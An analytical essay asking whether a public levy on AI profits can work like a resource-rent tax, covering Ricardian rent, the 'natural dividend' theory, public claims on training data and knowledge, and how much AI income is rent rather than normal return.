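# Can a public levy capture the windfall from advanced AI without discouraging investment? The resource-rent model and its limits

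## Economic rent, the natural dividend and the AI surplus

Economic rent is income above the amount needed to bring an investment, a worker or a resource into use. In principle, governments can tax it heavily without changing what anyone does. An oil company, for example, would still earn enough after the tax to make pumping the oil worthwhile. Several countries tax resource rent this way. Resource rent is the economic rent from a natural resource such as oil, a waterfall or a fishing ground. Politicians in the United States and elsewhere now want the public to share in the gains from artificial intelligence (AI), and some of them take oil and gas as their model. Whether the model fits depends largely on how much of an AI company's income is rent, so the term needs a fairly strict definition.

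### Rent, normal return and quasi-rent

Suppose that coal sells for $50 a ton, and that it costs $20 to produce at one mine and $30 at another. Those costs include wages, machinery and a normal return, which is the risk-adjusted return that investors require before they will put money in. The first mine earns a rent of $30 a ton and the second $20. A third mine with costs of $50 a ton earns no rent, but its owners have no reason to close it, because they still get their normal return. Company accounts would show a profit at all three mines, because accountants do not count the return that shareholders require as a cost. A large profit on a very large investment may therefore contain no rent.

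In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), the English economist David Ricardo explained rent by imagining three grades of farmland that yield 100, 90 and 80 quarters of corn for the same labour and capital (a quarter was a measure of grain). While the best land is plentiful, nobody pays to use it. Once a growing population pushes farmers on to the 90-quarter land, a landlord can charge ten quarters for the best land, because a farmer ends up with ninety either way. When the 80-quarter land comes into use, the rent on the best land rises to twenty and the middle grade starts to earn ten. The worst land in use earns no rent, and the cost of growing corn there sets the price, so corn would cost the same if landlords gave up all their rent. Ricardo also distinguished rent from the payment for barns, drains and fences. A farmer might pay the landlord a single sum for both,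 but the part that pays for improvements is a return on capital.

Land can earn rent indefinitely because it is a fixed factor, an input to production whose quantity investment cannot increase. Equipment, buildings and software are reproducible capital, so investors can produce more of it, and they usually do when returns are unusually high. Even minerals earn rent only where good deposits are scarce. Ricardo argued that mines would yield no rent if equally rich ones were abundant and open to anyone.

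He also remarked, with some irony, that for machinery to earn rent as land does, each year's new machines would have to be worse than the old ones, so that owners of the best machines kept their advantage. In computing, the new machines are better. A technical lead can still earn a surplus while it lasts, and *The Theory of Differential Rent*, an online introduction to Ricardo's idea, counts better machinery and irrigation among the possible sources. The two positions are compatible because the surplus from better equipment can disappear once others buy it too, while the surplus from more fertile land persists.

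Rent is harder to identify when part of the surplus rewards an earlier gamble. Suppose the owners of the $20 mine had searched five sites and found coal at only one, and that the four empty searches cost them $12 for every ton they eventually sold. The finished mine alone appears to earn a rent of $30 a ton, but the true rent is $18. The other $12 is quasi-rent, income that looks like rent once an investment has succeeded but that investors had to expect before they would invest. If the owners had known that the state would take all $30, they would not have searched. Their decision depends on expected rent, the surplus above the normal return that they foresee at the outset, after allowing for likely failures.

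### What makes a tax neutral

A tax is neutral if every investment worth making before tax is still worth making after it. Adding a third mine, with costs of $45 a ton, to the coal example can show how a neutral tax differs from one that is not neutral. Each mine pays either 60 percent of its rent or a royalty, here a flat $10 a ton.

| Cost per ton, normal return included | Rent before tax | Left after a 60% tax on rent | Left after a $10 royalty |
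|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $30 | $12 | $20 |
| $30 | $20 | $8 | $10 |
| $45 | $5 | $2 | −$5 |

Under the tax on rent, all three mines stay open, and the state collects $33 if each digs one ton. The royalty closes the $45 mine, which was worth running, and raises $20 from the other two. The owners of the cheapest mine would still prefer the royalty, which is one reason to be somewhat cautious about an industry's preferences between taxes.

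Lund (2009), in *Rent Taxation for Nonrenewable Resources*, reviewed more than thirty years of research on real mines and oil fields, which supports the general pattern. Royalties make the high-cost parts of a deposit unprofitable because they allow no deduction for costs. Raising the ordinary corporate tax rate for one industry can also make projects unprofitable that would have been profitable at a lower rate, because the ordinary tax does not fully exempt the normal return. The neutrality of a rent tax, though, depends on assumptions about how companies decide whether to invest. Lund mentions a suggestion that oil companies will not start a project unless they expect some minimum volume of rent, however good the percentage return. If the owners of the $45 mine would not operate it for less than $3 a ton, the tax on rent would close it too.

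### Moses and Brigham's natural dividend

Jonathon Moses, a professor at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, and Anne Margrethe Brigham, a researcher at the rural research institute Ruralis, have developed a theory of who should receive resource rent. *The Natural Dividend* (Moses and Brigham, 2023) was inspired by Thomas Paine's *Agrarian Justice*, Henry George's *Progress and Poverty* and Norway's management of its oil, though they insist that the book is not about Norway. They call resource rent the "natural dividend" and regard it as owed to the people who own the resource. In an earlier article on Norway's hopes for life after oil, *Den nye oljen* ("The New Oil"), Brigham and Moses (2021) measure the rent by subtracting all costs and a normal profit from the income that a resource brings in.

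Their argument about ownership starts from a parable, which the newsletter Progress and Poverty, named after George's book, retells in a review (Progress and Poverty's *Book Review*). A family with a large estate wants a well. It can dig the well itself or hire a contractor, whom it can pay in many ways, such as a fee in advance, an hourly wage or even a share of the water for the next three years. But it makes no sense for the contractor to demand exclusive ownership of the water for ever. The family stands for the community, the estate for the world and the contractor for private business.

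The parable is generous to business, since the contractor may earn a good profit and the family need not dig for itself. It persuades because listeners readily accept that the water was there before the contractor arrived and that it belonged to the family. An AI company looks more like a contractor who has made much of the water, perhaps with some of the family's materials.

Moses and Brigham divide the natural dividend into three parts and link each to a classical economist. Differential rent, linked to Ricardo, arises because the same labour and capital produce more from a rich vein of ore than from a poor one, or from a windy ridge than from a sheltered one. Locational rent, linked to Henry George, the American campaigner for taxing land, arises because a site near a market, a road or a power line can earn much more than an equally good site elsewhere. Neighbours and public authorities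 usually create these advantages.

Regulatory rent arises when an authority limits access to a resource, often for good reasons such as preventing overfishing, and the few licence holders can then charge more than they need to. Brigham and Moses argue that even gathering sea salt could yield a considerable rent if a state restricted it. They link this kind of rent to Karl Marx, who held in *Theories of Surplus Value* that where land is limited and already owned, landowners collect an "absolute" rent on top of the differential one, because capital cannot gain access to the land without them. The link is loose, since Marx was thinking more of landlords than of licensing authorities. Basu (2018), in *A Marxist Theory of Rent*, finds two forms of differential rent in Marx's theory alongside absolute rent.

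Of the three, regulatory rent is the easiest to apply outside natural resources. The reviewer at Progress and Poverty gives an example from personal experience, the narcolepsy drug sodium oxybate. The US government, worried about abuse, gave one company exclusive rights to make and distribute it. The drug now wholesales for about $83 a gram, up from roughly $1 in the late 1980s, adjusted for inflation. The reviewer treats the whole increase as rent, which is probably an overstatement, since tightly controlled distribution also costs money. But chemists described the drug in 1874, so the cost of discovering it cannot explain the price.

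### Four conditions behind the claim about taxation

In *The natural dividend*, an article in *Acta Sociologica*, Moses and Brigham (2024) describe the dividend as a windfall from society's regulation of "commonly held (and immobile) natural resources". They argue that a government can therefore tax it at a higher level "without distorting any underlying investment decisions", which is the part of the theory that matters most for AI. This claim is narrower than the idea that governments can safely tax any large profit, because it assumes that the resource has a common owner, that nobody made it, that it cannot move, and that officials can distinguish the surplus from costs.

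The case for common ownership is partly legal and partly moral. On the legal side, Brigham and Moses cite Norwegian laws more than a century old, a 1962 United Nations resolution on permanent sovereignty over natural resources, and a 2013 Supreme Court decision that Norway's wild fish belong to the Norwegian people. On the moral side, Moses and Brigham (2024) argue in the chapter *Who owns the sun?* that nature belongs to everyone in common, and that the value it produces stays common even after the state has granted someone exclusive use. They concede that this is harder to defend for land that has long been in private hands, and that taking such land back would be difficult and probably unfair.

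Common ownership does less for neutrality than the wording of the tax claim suggests. Ricardo's landlords were private owners, and taking away their rent would still not have changed the price of corn. Ownership gives the public a right to the money and, just as usefully, control over access, since a state that issues licences can announce its terms before anyone invests. Critics of AI proposals have raised the issue of ownership. Thomson Reuters' *Sanders Calls for Tax on Systemically Important AI Activity Payable in Equity* quotes the policy analyst Tad DeHaven, who objects that the public funds of Norway and Alaska hold revenue from resources that their governments already owned or controlled. His objection concerns who has a right to the money, not whether a levy would do economic harm.

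The harm from a tax depends much more on whether people have to make the thing being taxed. Mill, in *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), observed that landowners claim a share of output because they own something that no one produced. A tax can reduce the number of data centres, but not the amount of land. Oil is less like land than it looks, because someone has to find it. The economists Bryan Caplan and Zachary Gochenour asked in 2012 who would pay for exploration without the hope of a windfall. Moses and Brigham propose that the state bear part of the cost and risk of the search. They argue that investors will then accept a smaller and safer return, and they point to Norway, which takes 78 percent of oil profits and still attracts oil companies. This meets the objection for costs that the state can see and share, but it is less obvious how the state would share the cost of developing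 an idea.

Even with accurate accounts, it is hard to tell how much of a surplus comes from the resource and how much from the firm's skill. Suppose a rock lobster sells for $5 and costs $3 to catch, including normal profit. If a fisher finds a way to catch it for $2, the surplus rises from $2 to $3, and the extra dollar comes from skill, not from the sea. A tax that took the entire $3 would leave the next fisher with no reason to look for improvements. *Perspectives on Rent Generation and Rent Appropriation in Fisheries* (Bertheussen, 2023) accordingly distinguishes rent that arises within a firm from resource rent, which arises across the industry. The normal return is also hard to observe. Lund notes that companies know more than officials about the return they require. If officials set the figure too low, the tax takes part of the normal return, and if they set it too high, some rent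 goes untaxed.

A government has bargaining power over companies that extract natural resources because the resources cannot move. An oil company can leave the North Sea, but it cannot take the oil field along, and a rival may well want the licence. Leaving would therefore harm the company more than the state. By contrast, an AI company that moves its activity abroad may be able to take most of what made it profitable.

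In the book's third chapter, also called *The Natural Dividend* (online 2024), Moses and Brigham write that securing the dividend may be politically challenging but is not technically difficult. Authorities need a regime that treats the resource as common and allocates access to it, and instruments that keep the proceeds for the public. That seems about right for a waterfall, but securing the dividend becomes technically difficult where some of the four conditions are missing.

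### From oil fields to AI

People are applying these ideas to AI now because the sums have become very large and governments fear for their existing revenue. Investors place very high values on the leading AI companies, and the Tax Foundation, a US research group, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that a few American operators of giant data centres will make $581 billion of capital investments in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* gives official estimates that the US government will collect $1.8 trillion from payroll taxes this year but only $404 billion from corporate taxes. A technology that replaced paid work would therefore reduce the larger source of revenue. In May, Senator Elizabeth Warren called for taxes on data centres and on gains on unsold stock (Broadband Breakfast, *Elizabeth Warren*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders has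 introduced a bill that would make AI companies hand over shares to the government, on the ground that AI "is built on the collective knowledge of humanity" (The Trusted Professional, *Sanders Proposes AI Equity Tax to Fund Payments for Americans*). On August 6, Senator Ron Wyden released a draft plan for a tax on data centre operators (Route Fifty, *Senate Finance panel’s top Dem proposes excise tax on new data centers*, 2026).

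Some proposals borrow directly from the theory of rent. *Ground rent* (2024), an opinion piece from Brigham's institute, Ruralis, argued that the principle could apply far more generally to "super profit", once capital and labour have taken their share, and gave city property and tourism as examples. Vincent, who has long written about paying the public for its data, proposes a "commons-rent tax" that AI companies could avoid by showing which data their systems' capabilities came from. Some in Norway have called for a resource rent tax on data centres because of the energy they use. The first proposal treats excess profit of any kind as the resource, the second public data, and the third electricity.

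The AI surplus is the total gain from AI above all its costs, whether it goes to companies, workers or customers. Suppose a business would pay up to $100 to have a contract translated, and an AI company does it for $20. The AI company's costs are $15, including a normal return, but $3 of that is pay to sought-after engineers beyond what would keep them in the job. The surplus is $88, of which the customer gets $80, the engineers $3 and the company $5. A tax on the company's rent can reach only the $5, and some of that may be quasi-rent needed to cover the risk of failure. If competition pushed the price down to $15, the surplus would still be $88, but the company's rent would be zero. Forecasts of enormous benefits from AI are therefore poor evidence of how much a levy could raise.

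### The test for a levy

A levy on the AI surplus should raise revenue without making worthwhile investments unprofitable. Either aim is easy to meet alone. A tax with a rate of zero, for example, discourages no investment but raises nothing, and some real rent taxes have raised little more. Lund reports that Denmark's tax on oil rent collected almost nothing because it let companies deduct far more than they had spent. In *Structural Limits to Resource Rent Taxation*, Nassios (2026) finds that Australia's petroleum rent tax raises modest sums relative to the value of the country's gas exports. The Australian senator David Pocock complains that the tax raises less than the duty on beer, and in *We Cannot let Data Centres be a repeat of the Great Gas Scam* he warns against repeating the mistake with AI. These cases show that a country can have the right kind of tax and still collect very little,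 but low receipts do not prove that a rent tax is badly designed, since export revenue is not rent and an expensive gas project may earn little rent.

Taxes on revenue have the opposite problem. They raise money reliably, but some of it does not come from any surplus. Wyden's plan would tax the gross revenue of data centres at a low single-digit rate, and Michel (2026), in *Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100 Percent*, objects that such a tax could exceed an operator's profit. At a rate of 3 percent, for example, an operator with revenue of $100 and a profit of $2 would owe $3. Such operators would have to stop building or raise prices, which would pass the tax on to customers. Ostertag (2026), in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, similarly predicts that taxes on computing power would slow productivity growth and push investment abroad. This is a serious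 objection to a tax on an input, but a much weaker one to a tax that falls only on rent, at least where the source of the rent cannot move.

Investors decide before they know whether they will succeed, so the test has to be applied to expected rent, and a levy must leave the investment worthwhile on that basis. A tax that looks moderate beside the profits of the successful companies may still have deterred investors who could not know in advance which companies would succeed.

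## Deciding whether the public owns something AI companies use

A dividend is a payment to owners. Norway can treat its oil revenue as a dividend because the state owned the oil before any company drilled for it. A government can tax cigarettes without claiming to own the tobacco, but calling a levy on AI profits a dividend requires naming something that the public owns and the companies use. In an article quoted by Common Dreams, Senator Sanders named humanity's accumulated knowledge, creativity and labour, which he called "a public resource far more valuable than oil".

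Others have proposed narrower candidates. For each, it helps to ask whether the AI companies made it themselves, whether their use of it deprives anyone else, and exactly who owns it.

| Candidate | Did AI companies make it? | Does their use deprive others? | Who owns it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building sites, water power | No | Yes | A landowner or the state |
| Radio spectrum | No | Yes | The state, which licenses it |
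| Patents | Often | Yes, by design | The inventor, under a grant from the state |
| Publicly funded research | Some of it builds on their work | No | Taxpayers paid, but anyone may use most results |
| Writing and other training data | Very little | Not of the data itself | Millions of authors and publishers, or nobody |
| Accumulated knowledge | Only the latest additions | No | Nobody in law |

The candidates with the clearest owners probably explain the least of an AI company's profit.

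### Sites, state-granted rights and public research

A waterfall that powers a data centre passes all three tests. No company made it, the electricity the data centre uses cannot also run a smelter, and the law usually establishes who owns it. Owning the waterfall entitles the public to the waterfall's rent, which a smelter might pay just as readily, but not to what the AI company earns from its models.

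Spectrum is similar, since two transmitters on the same frequency interfere with each other. *Resource Rents*, a page from a wiki that promotes Henry George's ideas, lists it with oil and fisheries as a resource that human effort did not produce. *Total Economic Rents in Australia as a Source for Basic Income* (Flomenhoft, 2017) reproduces an estimate that Australia could collect about A$341 billion a year in economic rent, including A$206 billion from land, A$2.1 billion from spectrum and A$65 million from patents. These figures are rough because they rest on assumed percentages, but rights created by the state are clearly a small part of the total.

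Patents give the state a different kind of claim. *Taxing Tech Rents*, from the same wiki, points out that without the statute there would be no patent monopoly to tax. A government could therefore set a price before it grants the right. But the inventor made the invention, and patents exist to reward that effort, so much of the income is quasi-rent. The wiki also distinguishes patents from the advantages a large platform gets from its users and data, which would exist without any grant. An AI company whose lead comes from know-how and customers holds no licence that the state could price.

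The public has at least paid for research, and Sanders also rests his case on decades of publicly funded work, according to Business Report's *Bernie Sanders proposes national AI wealth fund*. But governments mostly paid for results that anyone could use, and companies that used them were accepting an open offer. *The Private Capture of Public Genius* (Armstrong, 2026) describes an older bargain of this kind. Telephone customers had subsidised research at AT&T's Bell Labs through their bills. In 1956, as part of an antitrust settlement, AT&T opened all 7,820 of its unexpired patents, free of royalties, to any American firm that asked. The public got its return as access to technology. A government could write a royalty or a shareholding into future research grants, but charging for results it gave away decades ago would change the terms after the fact.

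### Why training data is not like oil

Training data, the text, images and code from which a model learns, is a more promising candidate because AI companies made so little of it. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write the training text of 64 language models from scratch. It assumes that writers produce 30 words a minute, with no time to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At that rate, a 70,000-word novel costs about $150. Even so, writing the training text would typically cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. The cost exceeded a tenth of annual revenue for eight of the ten companies examined, and all of it for three, though AI revenues have since grown a great deal.

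The estimates are deliberately low as measures of labour. The same method puts the cost of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, when its 15th edition actually cost $32 million. But replacing something can cost far more than anyone would pay for it. A company that had to commission every word would commission many fewer, and most of the writers would have written anyway, for other reasons. The study establishes that AI companies got an enormous input almost free, but not how much of their profit comes from it.

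Unlike burning a barrel of oil, copying an article does not use it up. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (Williams, 2026) compares AI with the enclosure of English common land between about 1600 and 1800, when landowners turned shared fields into private property and villagers lost the right to use them. Williams concedes that, on a narrow view, the AI industry leaves the existing commons untouched.

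Ricardo's best land earned no rent while there was plenty of it, and text that everyone can copy never runs short. Williams notes that competing AI companies train on the same public collections, such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. An input that every competitor gets free gives none of them an advantage, and competition should pass much of its value to customers through lower prices. Data is more likely to earn rent when one company can keep it from its rivals, but such data usually already has a private owner.

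Williams's stronger complaint concerns the people who renew the commons. Volunteers who maintain open-source software have to sort through large numbers of machine-written contributions, and Wikipedia has banned nearly all contributions made with language models because so many were unacceptable. If AI drives such people away, it does deprive others of the articles and software they would have produced. That would justify a charge, but the charge should match the damage, so a company making a loss would owe as much as a profitable one that did the same harm.

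The comparison with oil is weakest on ownership. The oil under Norway's seabed has one owner, while people in every country wrote the world's web pages, and many of them hold copyright individually. Some have been able to enforce it. Anthropic agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case over books, and Williams takes this to be most of the money that has so far gone to the people whose work trained the models. Publishers and platforms such as Reddit have sold licences, as Kandpal and Raffel report, but most authors have received nothing.

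Sanders writes in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that wealthy people have "essentially" stolen the creative work of millions, and that it is time "for us to reclaim it". But theft creates a debt to the people who were robbed. If an AI company unlawfully copied a book owned by a novelist in Nairobi, it owes the novelist money, and a fund for Americans would not repay that debt. Works whose copyright has expired are closer to common property, but anyone, including AI companies, may use them for free.

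A data dividend pays people for the data they supply and is meant to repay contributors more widely. Some versions would pay each person for their own data, as if for work, and others would tax the companies and share the proceeds. Individual payments are difficult because most web pages carry no machine-readable record of who wrote them or where to send the money. *Taxing Tech Rents* treats the complaint about unpaid data as genuine but gives data dividends a low grade, because nobody has a working method for valuing one person's contribution.

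### The inheritance of knowledge

The broadest candidate is "social capital", which the public could claim to own without settling who wrote what. Herbert Simon, the American economist and Nobel laureate, made the argument in a reply to the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs's case for a universal basic income. By social capital he meant mainly stored knowledge, including the knowledge of how to organise and govern. People in rich countries earn far more than people in poor ones, and hardly anyone believes that effort explains the gap. Simon attributed most of it to social capital. He guessed that social capital produces about 90 percent of income in a country such as the United States, and thought that the members of a society should be regarded as owning it jointly. That reasoning could morally justify a flat income tax of 90 percent, but Simon suggested 70 percent. Half of the revenue would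 pay for all existing government programmes, and the rest would give every inhabitant about $8,000 a year. Earners would keep 30 percent of their income, three times the share he thought they had earned themselves.

*The Rich Are Hogging Our Common Inheritance*, an extract from a 2008 book by Gar Alperovitz and Daly, gives two more figures close to 90 percent. The economist Robert Solow attributed nearly 90 percent of American productivity growth from 1909 to 1949 to technical change in the broadest sense, and William Baumol credited innovation since 1870 with nearly 90 percent of present output. Alperovitz and Daly conclude that most modern wealth is an unearned gift from the past, and ask why it should not benefit everyone more evenly.

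Solow's figure describes growth, so it can't be used to divide a year's income. Simon's and Baumol's do describe income, but when inputs need each other, asking what would be lost without one of them doesn't show how much each earned. Suppose a farmer harvests 100 sacks of grain using inherited knowledge of crop rotation, and would harvest 10 without it. Knowledge then appears to have contributed 90 sacks. But without the farmer there would be no harvest, so the farmer appears to have contributed all 100. The two contributions add up to 190 sacks from a harvest of 100.

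Simon's argument also gives no reason to tax AI companies or rent in particular. Nurses and bus drivers depend on inherited knowledge too, so he proposed taxing all income at the same rate.

In a review of Alperovitz and Daly's *Unjust Deserts*, Watson (2009) objected that if past society made present profits possible, the moral claim belongs to past society and not to its living members. Defenders can answer that the dead left their knowledge to everyone, much as parents leave a house to all their children. That reply is fair, but it makes everyone alive an heir. Simon confined his proposal to a single country and expressly set aside justice between nations. This is a large omission for AI, because when a model is trained on text from the whole world, no single country has an obvious title to the inheritance.

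### Whether a contribution is enough

The public may have a claim even if nobody has lost anything. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, the philosophers Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, partly because it grows out of a "global tree of knowledge". They acknowledge that using knowledge does not use it up, and base the claim on reciprocity instead. They argue that science is a shared practice, sustained by people who add to knowledge as well as draw on it, and that those who benefit from it should make a fair return. Almost everyone alive also supports the work indirectly, for example by teaching, mining metals or paying taxes, and anyone who contributes should receive something.

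The best-known objection comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued that people who merely receive a public benefit do not have to pay for it. For example, if your neighbours put on a concert that you can hear from your window, they cannot charge you for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI developers actively choose to benefit, because they gather public knowledge on an industrial scale and make commercial products from it.

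This reply deals with the concert fairly well and makes it hard to argue that AI companies owe nothing simply because the web is still there after they copy it. But it supports a duty to contribute, which is weaker than a right of ownership. An owner can refuse access and set a price, while someone owed a fair return can ask only for what is fair, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh leave open how much that is. They also note that Nozick was writing about what others may enforce by coercion, and that enforcement without consent is more contested than the duty itself. A tax is coercive, so the duty alone does not quite justify one. Most people who do not follow Nozick will accept that a legislature may enforce such duties, but then the authority to enforce them comes from the legislature.

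### Vincent's commons-rent tax

In June 2026 Nicholas Vincent proposed a way to act on such a claim without finding each contributor. Five years earlier he and his colleagues had suggested taxing companies according to how much they depended on collective data, with the number of users as a rough measure, and had advised against trying to value each person's share. His "presumptive commons-rent tax" instead measures the AI system's capability. If a very capable system makes money, the tax authority presumes that part of its rent came from common data. Vincent defines common data broadly, to include Wikipedia, open-source code, works out of copyright, public web pages and the traces people leave on online services. The company can lower its bill by proving otherwise. This makes sense because only the company knows what it trained on.

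The company would list its data sources and record, with supporting documents, how it obtained each one, for example under licence, from its own staff or from a trust that manages data for contributors. It would also show how heavily it used each source and at what stage of training. It would run experiments, such as training a model without a particular source, to show that the source mattered for the capabilities in question. Independent auditors would review the evidence under rules set by the tax authority, and courts or tribunals would settle disputes.

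The taxable base is then

taxable base = rent × presumed share × (1 − share of the data contribution explained).

In Vincent's example, a system earns $10 billion a year in rent and the presumed share is 50 percent, so the tax base is $5 billion. If the company proves that half of the data contribution came from licensed or otherwise acceptable sources, the base falls to $2.5 billion. An illustrative 40 percent tax would then raise $1 billion instead of $2 billion. A company that could prove this for all of the data contribution would owe almost nothing.

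The example begins with $10 billion of rent, so somebody must already have separated the rent from the normal return, and the presumption doesn't help with that. The 50 percent is also arbitrary, as Vincent more or less admits. He calls it a placeholder and mentions that the same figure appears in Sanders's proposal, where it is the share of a company that the public would own, not an estimate of what data contributes. Better research would not uncover a true figure, because a model needs both data and computers, and nobody can divide the result between them, just as nobody can divide the farmer's harvest. A legislature could still choose 50 percent as a convention, but it would then work like any other tax rate.

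Another problem with using capability as the measure is that the tax falls partly on skill. If two companies train on the same data and one has better engineers, its model will be more capable. Under Vincent's scheme, that company faces a higher presumed rate and has to explain more, although it took no more from the commons.

Tracing capabilities back to data is also harder than the procedure implies. The classical way to measure a training example's influence is to estimate how the model would change without it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls this calculation intractable at the scale of its models and searches for similar passages instead, which does not establish cause. *DebugLM* (2026) warns that influence estimates become unstable when a model goes through several stages of training, as modern models do. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of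 Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven models and five tasks and found little agreement between methods of different types. A company could presumably choose the method that gave it the lowest levy.

Vincent needs to measure only the influence of whole sources, which is easier to test than the influence of single documents. But these tests can also mislead. If the facts in Wikipedia also appear on a thousand other sites, training without Wikipedia changes little, and the same may be true of each of the other sites. Each source then looks dispensable, even though removing all of them would leave the model without those facts. The result also depends on which benchmark is used, because a benchmark samples only one facet of a capability, as *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) points out.

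A company could also reduce its tax bill by buying a licence from a social media platform whose users wrote the posts but receive nothing. Vincent asks for proof of fair acquisition and close scrutiny of licences between related companies, but auditors would have to look beyond the terms of a great many contracts. The tax would still give AI companies a good reason to keep records and pay for data. It seems more useful as a penalty for undocumented training data than as a measure of what the public is owed.

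### If the ownership claim fails

The public has a reasonable claim to some return from the inputs that matter most to AI, but not a convincing claim to own them. Without ownership, the argument for a dividend in Moses and Brigham's sense no longer holds. Nor can a government answer people who dislike redistribution with Flomenhoft's argument that collecting rent from common property takes nobody's income, because the rent always belonged to the public. If it cannot show that the public owns the input, it has to admit that it is taking income from shareholders and explain why. It also cannot withhold access until a company accepts its terms, as an owner could.

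Authors can still sue for infringement, and the public can still charge for its land and spectrum. More importantly, the efficiency case for taxing rent holds whoever owns the inputs, as it did with Ricardo's private landlords. Arguments from need don't depend on public ownership either, such as the argument that a state losing payroll taxes to automation must find revenue elsewhere.

Nayebi (2026), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, calculates how productive AI would have to become before the public's share of the capital income it generates could fund payments worth 11 percent of the US economy. AI must make automated tasks about 5.6 times as productive as they are today if the public captures about 15 percent of that income, or 3.2 times if it captures a third. The calculation does not require settling who owns what, and the result is the same whether the money comes from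 taxes or public shareholdings. Nayebi simply assumes that some of the gains should be shared, and his "AI rents" include the normal return on capital, which a neutral tax would have to exempt.

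## Separating rent from the return on capital and skill

A neutral tax has to exempt the normal return, so before setting a rate a government needs to know how much of the income from AI exceeds that return. This is fairly easy for hydropower, because the dam and turbines have a known cost and the river is natural. AI companies, however, built, bought or hired nearly everything that earns their income, and rivals can do the same with much of it.

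### How little of an innovation becomes profit

A tax on companies can reach only the part of the AI surplus that companies keep, and companies kept only a small part of the surplus from past innovations. William Nordhaus estimated this share in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), whose title refers to Joseph Schumpeter's view of temporary monopoly profit as the reward for innovation. Nordhaus reasoned that if innovators kept a large share of each cost saving, prices would fall by less than costs, so profit margins would widen whenever productivity rose. He applied equations for this effect to American nonfarm businesses from 1948 to 2001 and estimated that innovators kept about 7 percent of the gain at first. He judged that this share then shrank by about 20 percent a year as others copied the innovation, which left innovators with about 2.2 percent of the total gain.

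To combine the two numbers roughly, suppose an innovation saves $100 a year forever. At a discount rate of 9 percent, those savings are worth about $1,110 today. The innovator's share starts at $7 a year and shrinks by a fifth annually, so it is worth about $24 today, or 2.2 percent of the total.

This share is an average over half a century, and it includes many improvements that anyone could copy at once. A company with strong patents, or with customers who cannot easily leave, would keep more. Still, if AI produced a surplus of $1 trillion a year and companies kept the average share, a 50 percent tax on their rent would raise about $11 billion.

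### A model with a factor that nobody can reproduce

Someone then has to divide the companies' part into rent and normal return. Two economists, Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, use a simple model to explain why this matters. They describe an economy in which human labour no longer counts and output is

Y = A·K^γ·F^(1−γ).

Y is output, A is productivity, K is reproducible capital and F is a fixed factor such as land. The exponent γ lies between 0 and 1. In a competitive market, the owners of K receive a fraction γ of output and the owners of F receive the rest.

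For example, suppose γ is one half, A is 1 and F is 100 units, so output is ten times the square root of K. If investors require 5 percent a year and capital never wears out, they will add capital until the last dollar earns 5 cents a year, which happens when K reaches $10,000. Output is then $1,000 a year, and each group of owners gets half.

| | No tax | 20% tax on F's income | 20% tax on K's income | 20% tax on both |
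|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | $10,000 | $10,000 | $6,400 | $6,400 |
| Output per year | $1,000 | $1,000 | $800 | $800 |
| Tax revenue | $0 | $100 | $80 | $160 |
| Left for owners of F | $500 | $400 | $400 | $320 |
| Return on K after tax | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A tax on F's income takes money from the owners, but they can't respond by producing less of F, and they still earn something from it at any tax rate below 100 percent. A tax on K's income reduces investment. If the rate is 20 percent, investors who require 5 percent after tax need 6.25 percent before it, so they invest only $6,400. They still earn 5 percent on what they invest, so the owners of F bear the whole cost, because they have less capital to work with. The owners lose $100 and the state collects $80, which leaves a net loss of $20.

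Korinek and Lockwood prefer a consumption tax, which falls on income from both K and F when the owners spend it and does not penalise saving. In their model, a 25 percent consumption tax takes the same share of F's income as a 20 percent tax on that income. But evasion and administrative costs limit how high a consumption tax can go, and a government that has reached the limit may have to tax capital as well. If officials cannot distinguish K from F, they must tax both at the same rate. Korinek and Lockwood conclude that this rate should be higher than it would be if all capital were reproducible.

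The last two columns of the table show why. Extending the tax from K to F doubles the revenue and leaves the loss at $20. The case for a higher rate is stronger if F earns a large share of income, or if a few people own most of it. This is useful advice for a government with poor information, but it depends on F's share of income. The formula fixes that share in advance at 1 − γ, and nobody knows what it is for AI.

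They suggest that fixed factors in an AI economy may include radio spectrum, orbital slots for satellites, deposits of rare-earth metals and datasets that nobody can replicate. They also warn that some factors are fixed only in the short run. Exploration may add to the known deposits of rare earths, for example, and a heavy tax would discourage the search. They extend the argument to monopoly profits, but caution that some of these may be quasi-rent. This matters a great deal for AI, where people often invest in the hope of a temporary monopoly.

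### Where the AI industry's profits arise

Customers' payments for AI pass through several layers of companies, each buying inputs from the one below. Profit in any layer could be rent, a normal return or quasi-rent. A practical test is whether new investment would compete the profit away, and how soon. The times in this table are rough judgments.

| Layer | What is scarce now | Could investment produce more? | How soon? |
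|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and memory | The best designs, factory capacity | Yes, at great expense | Two to five years |
| Data centres and power | Grid connections, good sites | More buildings and power plants, but not more waterfalls | One to ten years |
| Model developers | The most capable models | Yes | Months to match a given model |
| Researchers | Experience of training the largest models | Yes, through study and practice | Several years |
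| Companies using AI | Mostly advantages they already had | Yes, where entry is easy | Months to a few years |

The clearest profits are in chips, above all at Nvidia, the leading designer of AI processors. For the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, it reported revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice the figure of a year earlier, and operating income of $77.5 billion, or 67 cents of every dollar of revenue.

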